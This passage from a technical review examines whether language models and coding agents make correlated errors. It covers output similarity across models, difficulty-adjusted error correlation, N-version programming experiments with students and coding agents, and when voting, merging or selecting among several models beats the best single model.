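Models from different developers also give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models, concentrating on 25 of them, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They compared the answers' meanings using embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, and found that average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be shared data pipelines or training data contaminated with machine-written text, but they could not check because the companies keep the details secret.

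These similarity figures are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as a reference, with a similarity close to 0.1, but any two answers to the same prompt will share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the similarity of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, Jiang and colleagues' threshold for convergence.

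Some convergence remained after this correction. The original same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Metaphors for time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried. Neither paper measured how often people would choose the same metaphor.

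A team that uses several models to generate ideas can expect repetition. These results are weak evidence about how well several models would catch mistakes, because similarity in meaning did not predict shared wrong answers in Tieman and Markou's tests.

### Shared difficulty or shared blind spots

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested nine small models on 1,560 questions and found that models from the same pre-training lineage did not share more errors than models from different lineages. When two models from the same lineage were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10.3 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. For models from different lineages, the excess was 11.6 points. On an earlier set of 360 questions, the excess was 1.2 points within lineages and 3.5 points across them. Rozza and colleagues conclude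 that lineage does not predict correlated error and that choosing models from different families is not a reliable way to avoid it.

Their sample is too narrow to settle the question. All nine models had at most 3 billion parameters, and six were Qwen models. The count of ten same-lineage pairs implies that the five Qwen2.5 models formed one lineage and Qwen3 another, so some of the "different" pairs consisted of two Qwen models. Three of the nine models scored below 33% on a benchmark of mostly four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. A model that is nearly guessing makes scattered errors regardless of its lineage, which could hide an effect of lineage. Kim and colleagues tested far more models, adjusted for accuracy, and found that a shared developer or architecture increased error overlap, though only by a few points.

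Models may fail together mainly because some questions are hard. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) analysed past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions and found a median CAPA of 0.498. He then adjusted for difficulty using item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. After the adjustment, the median correlation between models' errors was −0.018, so the errors of a typical pair were almost uncorrelated. CAPA and this correlation are different measures, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much of the overlap difficulty explains.

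Only 4.2% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common for Zinner to compare them, so he also gave 1,500 new questions to ten models through fixed online services. This time, a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained between families after the adjustment. In both datasets, grouping models by how they failed barely matched grouping them by developer. In both of his tests, replacing one model service with another separated errors more than varying the source of evidence did, contrary to Zinner's expectation. He cautions against treating the number of vendors in a team as the number of independent judgements.

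Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show why an adjustment for difficulty can give a misleading result. Garg was also one of the authors of the 2025 paper with Kim, and the new paper reanalyses the same two leaderboards. It uses this formula for the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly:

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is higher for easier questions, and *a*ᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Jo and colleagues compared each result with its predicted probability and measured whether two models tended to deviate from the predictions on the same questions. When the predictions left out question difficulty, most pairs of models had clearly correlated errors. Including difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and made some slightly negative.

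In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the same formula to OpenAI's models alone. These models presumably share much of their training, but their errors appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation among them reappeared as Jo and colleagues added models from other developers. Only the set of models used to estimate difficulty had changed, while the OpenAI models' answers stayed the same.

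For example, suppose that every model on a panel has learned the same falsehood from the web and so fails the same 10 questions out of 100. On the other 90 questions, each model errs independently 10% of the time. Each model is then wrong on 19% of the questions. Two independent models with that error rate would fail together on 3.6% of questions, but two models from this panel fail together on 10.9%. The adjustment misses this excess because it estimates difficulty from the panel's own results. The 10 questions look extremely hard, so it predicts that every model will fail them, and no excess correlation is left. If the panel also included models that had not been trained on the falsehood and answered correctly, the 10 questions would look easier, and the joint failures would show up as correlation.

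Jo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a statistical model with enough hidden factors can represent any pattern of joint successes and failures as independent after adjusting for those factors. A correlation of zero after adjustment therefore doesn't rule out a common cause, because that cause may be one of the factors adjusted for. The analyst chooses whether "difficulty" should include a falsehood that all the models learned.

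Estimating difficulty from models outside the group under study can reduce the problem. Hossain and colleagues did this with small open-weight models, and the correlation among the leading models hardly changed. A blind spot that only the leading models share could explain this result, but so could errors in the answer key, because good models would all lose marks for the same correct answers.

Another approach looks for structure that difficulty cannot explain. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters. The clusters appeared to follow the models' origins, such as a common contributor, family or development process, rather than strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share some behaviour beyond what difficulty explains. They found no such clusters on HELM, and could not tell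 whether its models were independent or too alike for the test to work.

Question difficulty probably accounts for much of the overlap in errors, and the raw figures overstate how much of it comes from shared training. But a near-zero figure like Zinner's does not show that a mixed team has no shared blind spots. The more similar the sampled models are, the more of their shared failures an adjustment for difficulty will attribute to the questions.

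### Why joint failure matters whatever its cause

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, states that if a team always returns an answer that one of its members gave, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the proportion of questions that every member gets wrong. If three models are all wrong on the same 10% of questions, no vote among them can be right more than 90% of the time. The limit is the same whether those questions were hard or the models had all learned the same falsehood, although the cause affects the choice of remedy.

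A team can easily fall short of the limit, because it must also recognise which member is right. At least one of Rozza and colleagues' nine models was right on 94.2% of questions, but a simple majority vote was right on only 63.0%.

Joint failure also affects people when organisations never combine their models' outputs. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview if each firm ranked them at random, and 75% would get none if every firm used the same model. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, but a good candidate whom every model underrates also gets no interview at any of the 20 firms, whether because the models learned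 the same bias or because the résumé was hard to interpret.

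## Do coding agents fail independently when they write the same program?

Programs are a good test of whether separate authors make the same mistakes. Researchers can run a program on a million inputs and see exactly which ones it fails on, while an exam question shows only whether a model chose the right answer.

N-version programming, the method that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, dates from the 1970s. Separately written versions of a program run together and vote on each output. Instead of voting, some systems stop when the versions disagree. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, for example, used two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. The method is expensive with human programmers because each version needs its own developers. Coding agents, which can write, run and correct programs, remove most of that cost.

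### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program, for an imaginary anti-missile system, read up to 100 radar points, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

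Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a new set for each program so that the tests would not filter out mistakes the programs had in common. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from those of a reference program.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if their failures had been independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared university did not explain the overlap.

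About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts they found hardest, and the answers were very similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that shared difficulty makes failures coincide.

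Algirdas Avizienis, an early developer of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual methods and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs also found dependent failures, and one of the critics was on its team. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had concluded only that reliability predictions based on independence may be far too optimistic, not that voting is useless.

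Voting greatly reduced failures in their data. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on an average of 698 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 37, or 19 times fewer. But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that a majority of three would have failed on only about one input in a million.

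### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models, each running in one of five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification word for word, along with 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers. Twelve configurations produced no usable program, five programs crashed, and four gave a wrong output in the 200-case acceptance test. The researchers then ran the other 48 programs on the million inputs.

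Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence.

The observed number is 3.7 times the expected one, compared with about ten times in 1986. The lower ratio may not mean that the agents' mistakes were more varied than the students', because the count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which eighteen fail. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Votes of three programs give a fairer comparison, and by that measure the agents' failures were much more dependent. The average vote among the agents' programs failed more than 400 times as often as it would have under independence, compared with about 34 times for the students' programs.

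Nearly all of the agents' joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Three of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the mistake affected two of them. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The circumcircle is larger if the triangle has an angle above 90 degrees; otherwise the two circles are the same. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

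The mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs from several coding tools. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, in which each program had failed at least once. In 81 pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. The acceptance test was unlikely to catch the mistake, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

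The task may make joint failures more likely. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the launch program combines many intermediate results with "or", so one true result can hide an error in the others. An error affects the output only on inputs where no other result hides it, and those inputs tend to be the same for every version. Bishop suggests that the task could be close to a worst case for this effect. The effect can explain why unrelated mistakes cause failures on the same inputs, but most of the agents' joint failures came from the same mistake.

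Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The average program failed 387 times, while the average majority vote failed 131 times. Voting also raised the share that never failed, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The worst groups failed 419 times, because a group fails on all the shared inputs whenever at least two members have the circle mistake. The published counts imply that 31% of groups had at least two such members.

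Voting removed almost all the failures that programs did not share, but few of the shared ones. The average program failed 387 times. About 157 of those failures were on the 419 inputs where programs shared failures, and voting reduced them only to 131. Voting reduced the other 230 to less than one. However, most of those 230 were due to one program that failed 10,469 times and raised the average. Without that program, the average would be about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a group, so voting would remove less than a third of the failures instead of two thirds.

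### Specifications as a common cause

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition was hard, but the specification unambiguously asks for a circle that contains the points.

The conditions about angles were ambiguous. The program must check whether an angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is a given margin. A programmer can measure either the inside angle, which never exceeds π, or the outside angle. Both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the supplied function compared numbers to only six significant digits, so the results differed in borderline cases. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outside angle and counted as failing in these cases. The specification's glossary allows measurement in either direction, so these failures are disagreements with the reference program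 more than mistakes.

Knight and Leveson attributed the common faults to the programmers rather than to the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed several ambiguities. Four of their students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson thought this mistake came from a poor understanding of numerical calculation.

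In many of the other experiments that Bishop reviewed, the specification was the main source of common faults. In one, programmers wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor. The researchers found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification, so testing had removed most of the coding errors but few of the specification errors. More formal notation reduced omissions and ambiguities in several experiments. Giving each team its own specification could also help, but the specifications may not all describe the same program.

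Disagreement between versions can expose an ambiguous passage in a specification. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving the specification to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs behave alike. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguous requirements made outputs vary more, both between models and between repeated attempts by one model. Agreement is weaker evidence that a specification is sound, because agents may all misread an unclear sentence in the same way or all correctly implement a requirement that is wrong.

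Checking for any disagreement also catches more mistakes than voting does. Suppose a system stops and raises an alarm whenever its three programs differ. It then misses the circle mistake only if all three programs contain it, as in about 5% of the possible groups in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Majority voting would accept the mistake in 31% of groups. But a system that checks for any disagreement also stops when a vote would have given the right answer. This matters less during development, when a programmer can investigate each disagreement. In one project Bishop describes, comparing versions this way found 31 of 33 known faults.

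Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied pairs of programs that fail as a system only if both fail on the same input, as with an emergency shutdown that either program can trigger. They had 14 models write programs for three old contest problems, and also paired some of these with programs people wrote before language models were common. Pairing programs could improve reliability, especially when they came from different sources. The size of the gain depended on the problem, the programming language and the code-generation settings, and correlated failures remained.

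### How much of the possible gain does voting achieve?

A single task can't show how often agents share a mistake as widely as they shared the circle error. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model attempted every problem five times for each combination of language (Python, C++, Java, C or Rust) and prompt style (asking for a solution directly, for step-by-step reasoning or for something unconventional). Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest.

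They measured the results by redundancy effectiveness, which is the share of the gain possible under independence that voting actually achieves:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of members)

Reliability here means passing every test for a problem. Nogueira and colleagues calculate expected reliability from the share of tests each program passes. They use these shares to find the probability that a majority of the programs would pass any one test, then raise that probability to the power of the number of tests.

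Suppose three programs each fail 2 of 20 tests. None passes every test, so their average reliability is 0. If their failures are independent, a majority vote passes any one test with probability 0.972 and all 20 with probability 0.57, so the possible gain is 0.57. If all three programs fail the same two tests, the vote fails those tests too, and the actual gain is 0. Nogueira and colleagues add up the actual and possible gains over many such groups, then divide the total actual gain by the total possible gain.

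The table shows redundancy effectiveness for votes of three.

| Characteristic | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt asked for an unusual solution. All twelve models gained more from a vote with other models than from a vote among their own attempts. When the vote used five programs instead of three, the figure for mixed models stayed at 0.44 and the figure for single models fell to 0.24.

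Even mixed models therefore achieved less than half of the possible gain. Some of the shortfall arises because the expected figure treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, when some are harder for every model.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues' overlap score, which is 0 when failures are independent, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The correlation itself probably increased much less, because the score also rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

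Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. By contrast, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some apparently different errors in the students' programs caused failures on the same inputs. A designer therefore can't tell how often programs will fail together just by counting the bugs they share.

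### Average member or best member

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models are not independent enough for it to work well. The table shows that their results are more similar than these conclusions suggest.

| Experiment | Measure | Average single program | Average vote of three | Best alternative without voting |
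|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | Failures per million inputs | 698 | 37 | 0 (best program) |
| Ron and colleagues | Failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 | 0 (best program) |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Problems with at least one failed test | 12% | 10% | 2% (best model) |

In all three experiments, voting was better than choosing a program at random and worse than using the best one. Redundancy can therefore help even when failures are far from independent, but its value depends on whether the designer can identify the best program or model in advance.

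It is difficult to tell which individual programs are reliable. Knight and Leveson found the six programs that never failed only by comparing a million results with those of a trusted reference program, and a designer who already had such a program would not need another. When several programs pass all the available tests, the designer can only choose one at random, and a vote is likely to be more reliable than that choice.

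A model's general record is easier to establish. Nogueira and colleagues found that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. They attribute the pairing's failure to beat GPT-OSS alone to correlated failures, but the voting setup could also contribute, because when two models share three votes, the weaker one sometimes gets two. They recommend testing the strongest single model before paying for a team. They did not test the largest models available, so the gap between the best model and a mixed team may differ for those.

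In Ron and colleagues' study, the best single source was also the better choice in hindsight. None of the 11 programs admitted from Codex failed on any of the million inputs, so a designer who used one of them would have done better than the average mixed group. But the acceptance test would not have led the designer to choose Codex, because only 11 of its 15 attempts passed, while all six of Cursor's did. Some of those Cursor programs later failed.

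The benefit of voting does not rise or fall predictably as programs become more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst of the students' programs one at a time and recalculated the ratio of a single program's failure rate to that of a majority vote among three. The ratio fell from 19 to 7 and later rose as high as 92. The NASA experiment tested its programs under six sets of conditions. The ratio was about 2 under the set where single programs were most reliable and 64 under another where they failed far more often.

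## When does a team of different models beat the best single model?

Voting among programs beat the average program but lost to the best one. Most teams of models that answer questions show the same pattern. A team can beat its best member only if it makes up for the extra mistakes of its weaker members.

### Quality against diversity

Suppose three models vote on 100 yes-or-no questions. Models A and B each get 10 wrong. Both are wrong on 4 questions, and only one is wrong on another 12. The third model's vote matters only on those 12, because A and B outvote it whenever they agree. The table compares three candidates for the third model.

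| Third model | Its errors | Its errors where A and B disagree | Errors of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (strong, similar to A and B) | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| D (weaker, different) | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| E (weaker, different) | 20 | 8 | 12 |

With C, the team is no more accurate than A alone. Replacing C with D helps, even though D makes twice as many errors, because nearly all of them are on questions where D's vote can't change the result. Replacing C with E makes the team less accurate than A alone, because E is wrong on two thirds of the questions that A and B disagree about. Yet E is as accurate as D, and it also looks different from A and B because half of its errors are on questions they both get right. If strong models mostly disagree on hard questions, a weak model is more likely to resemble E than D.

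Measures of diversity can obscure this because weak models also disagree more. For any two models,

average error rate = joint failure rate + ½ · (rate at which exactly one is wrong)

If two pairs of models are equally accurate, the pair with more disagreements fails together less often. If their accuracy differs, more disagreement may only mean more errors. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested 30 models on 356 multiple-choice questions. One measure of diversity, the proportion of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, was little more than a measure of low accuracy (rank correlation 0.99). After adjusting for accuracy, the most consistent predictor of a vote's success was how rarely the members failed together.

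Kim also formed all 4,060 possible teams of three. In every team, another member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong, but the vote beat the best member in only 10% of teams. Kim had identified the best member using the same questions, which slightly biased the comparison in its favor. When he chose it on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of teams. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports similar results for 455 teams of three, whose votes were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than their best members on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. Most teams in both papers had members of unequal quality, so these results describe teams assembled without careful selection.

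A weaker model can still help a team if its vote counts for less. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), balanced weights worked well for models of similar accuracy with different strengths. When one model was much better than the other, combining them helped only if the weaker model had between a twelfth and a sixth of the total weight. With so little weight, the weaker model can change the result only when the stronger model's own samples are almost evenly split.

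### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, argue that diversity matters more than the number of agents. They start from a limit that applies to any team. Let *X* be the task, *Y* the correct answer and *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ everything the agents write. H(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty about the answer given the task, measured in bits. For example, it is 2 bits if four options are equally likely. The agents' outputs can't provide more information about the answer than this:

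I(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ; *Y* | *X*) ≤ H(*Y* | *X*)

The limit is the same for identical and different agents, so it does not by itself favour diversity. To show how diversity could help, Yang and colleagues add a model in which a team has *K* "effective channels", or sources of evidence that do not repeat one another. The answer depends on several independent pieces of evidence, and each channel has the same probability α of revealing each piece, regardless of what the other channels reveal. On average, *K* channels then leave at most a fraction (1 − α)^*K* of the original uncertainty. If α is 0.3, this maximum is 70% for one channel, 49% for two and about 6% for eight. Copies of one agent add few new channels, while different agents may add more.

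The theory therefore assumes the independence that a designer needs to establish, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may depend on one another in more complex ways. The theory also describes how much information the agents' outputs contain, but a majority vote may discard much of that information.

To estimate the number of channels without knowing the correct answers, Yang and colleagues calculate a quantity called *K*\*:

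1. Convert each agent's output into an embedding and scale it to length 1.
2. Make a table of the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs, and divide every entry by the number of outputs.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1, and calculate *K*\* = 2^(−Σ λ log₂ λ).

*K*\* is 1 if all the embeddings are identical and *n* if they are all unrelated. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and *K*\* is 1.38.

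Because *K*\* compares meanings, it also counts differences that have nothing to do with errors. On a set of school science questions, giving copies of a model different personas raised *K*\* from 1.20 to 1.35 but raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.2 points. Mixing models raised *K*\* less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy more, by 2.5 points.

The main experiments used three small open-weight models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and seven benchmarks. Sixteen identical agents were right 65.3% of the time when they voted, while two agents with different models and personas were right 67.7% of the time. Four agents that differed only in their models reached 67.3%. But the 65.3% is an average over the three models, so the result shows that a mixed pair can match sixteen copies of a typical model, not that it can match the best of the three.

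Fortuna and Bertalanič did compare mixed teams with their best members. They combined five models of about this size, including the same three, and the vote was right 39.8% of the time, 7.8 points above the average member but 2.5 points below the best one. They also searched eight stronger models for the best team of five. Its vote was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 86.8% for its strongest member.

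The same five small models did beat their best member at rough numerical estimates. The team's combined estimate was off by an average of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best member. Averaging can make overestimates and underestimates cancel out even if no member is close to the truth, whereas a vote can only select an answer that some member gave.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

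Larger and newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting did not help because the models failed together.

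Unequal accuracy probably contributed too, because the vote gave Command R, which scored 57.7%, as much weight as Gemini. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy. The vote beat that average by nearly 10 points but was less accurate than four of the models. A vote among the four strongest models would help show how much of the shortfall came from weak models and how much from shared mistakes.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models' combined knowledge covers the answers, although no vote can recover them. But some of those right answers may have been lucky, since if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that at least one model was right on each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but that every model failed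 on 10 of them when the options were removed.

### Merging answers into a new one

In a mixture-of-agents system, several "proposer" models answer a question, and an "aggregator" model reads their answers and writes a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a mixture of open-weight models outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model compares responses to everyday instructions with GPT-4's.

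*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gain came from mixing models. It replaced the six different proposers with six samples from the best one, a method called Self-MoA. Self-MoA won 65.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the mixed team won 59.1%. The best proposer won 53.1% on its own and the worst won 25.4%. Merging answers helped in both cases, but mixing in weaker models reduced the benefit.

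They then varied the proposers and the sampling temperature to create more than 70 teams. Teams did better when the proposers' average accuracy was higher and when their outputs were more diverse. Depending on the benchmark, a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy improved results 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity.

Mixing models did not reliably beat using the best one alone, even when the models were about equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B had almost the same accuracy on a general knowledge test. Accuracy was 71.3% with six Llama proposers, 70.7% with three of each, and 69.0% with six Qwen proposers. Mixing did win, by up to 0.35 points, on a combination of three subjects that each had a different best model. But a system that knew the subject in advance and used only the best model for it scored 2.7 points higher than the best mixture.

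*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found a clearer benefit among six selected models of similar quality, with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Three different models beat three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average, and the gain was positive in all 60 splits of the data. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples of the best model. On a maths benchmark where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

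An aggregator may also improve on an answer simply because it attempts the question again. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore compares full teams with aggregators that see only one answer or several copies of the same answer. Without such controls, researchers could mistake gains from revising a draft for gains from diversity.

### The selection bottleneck

A majority vote is correct only when most members are right, while a perfect selector is correct whenever at least one member is. Two teams can therefore have equally accurate members and the same overlap in errors between every pair, yet one can suit voting and the other selection. The table shows two imaginary teams of three models that answer 100 yes-or-no questions.

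| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each model | 50 | 50 |
| Joint errors by each pair | 25 | 25 |
| Questions all three get wrong | 25 | 0 |
| Errors by majority vote | 25 | 75 |
| Errors by a perfect selector | 25 | 0 |

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the quality of selection explains why studies of mixed teams reach opposite conclusions. Let *M* be the average quality of a team's answers and *O* the average quality of the best answer to each question. They model the quality of the final output as

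*s* · *O* + (1 − *s*) · *M*

where *s* is 0 for a selector that picks at random and 1 for one that always picks the best answer. If the best single model has average quality *B*, the mixed team beats it only when *s* exceeds

(*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

If *B* is 80, *M* is 74 and *O* is 90, the selector must achieve at least 6/16, or 0.375, of the possible improvement over a random pick. If a weaker but more unusual member lowers *M* to 68 and raises *O* to 92, the threshold rises to 12/24, or 0.5. Weaker members therefore require a better selector, even when they sometimes give the best answer.

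To test this, Maryanskyy and colleagues gave 42 open-ended tasks, such as code review and policy analysis, to teams of three agents. They tried three ways of producing a team's final answer: three judge models compared the answers and picked one, the agents themselves voted for the best answer, or one model merged all the answers. Judges then compared the result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better.

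| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One model merges | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |

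The original judges had also selected the winning answers, so they probably scored those answers too high. The independent judges ranked the methods in a similar order but found much smaller effects. The team that included Haiku, a weaker model, scored high, which fits the idea that a good selector can ignore bad answers. However, Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance and call it exploratory.

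The experiment does not establish that the mixed team beat its best member. It always compared the team with Opus, so if the judges usually preferred GPT-5.4 or Gemini, the team could win just by picking that model's answers. The poor result for merging also conflicts with Li and colleagues, whose merged answers beat every individual proposer on AlpacaEval 2.0. The formula can't represent that result, because the output quality it predicts never exceeds that of the best available answer. Maryanskyy and colleagues present their account of the earlier disagreement as a hypothesis.

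Instead of using a judge, a system can have each model rate its own answer and keep the answer with the highest rating. However, different models may use the same scale differently, so an overconfident model can win with a worse answer. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), which studied models that read both images and text, found that repeated samples of one model were among the easiest teams to use with such ratings.

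A router chooses a model before seeing any answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best router was right 90.6% of the time and the best single model 90.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Another router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the same model for every question. Routing works only if the question indicates which model will get it right, as it can when each model specialises in a different subject.

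### One vote per model family

If several members come from one model family, their shared mistakes can dominate a vote. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, and five were versions of Qwen2.5. The 17 models' votes were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes, depending on the benchmark. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong.

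Bugaud's remedy is to vote within each family and then among the families. On the questions where the majority had outvoted the best model, this raised accuracy from zero to between 18% and 26%. But it gave weak families more influence on other questions. Replacing a vote that weighted models by accuracy with this one lowered overall accuracy from 86.7% to 86.6% on one benchmark and from 85.9% to 85.3% on another, and raised it from 64.0% to 64.2% on a third.

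Family voting can be expected to help when three conditions hold: errors are more strongly correlated within families than between them, some families have many more members than others, and every family is right more than half the time on two-option questions. Family voting did the most harm on a benchmark that required reading text in images, where two families were wrong more than half the time.

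A softer correction worked better. It divided each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4, so the five Qwen2.5 models together counted for about 2.6 votes instead of five or one. It then gave more weight to families with a strong member. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

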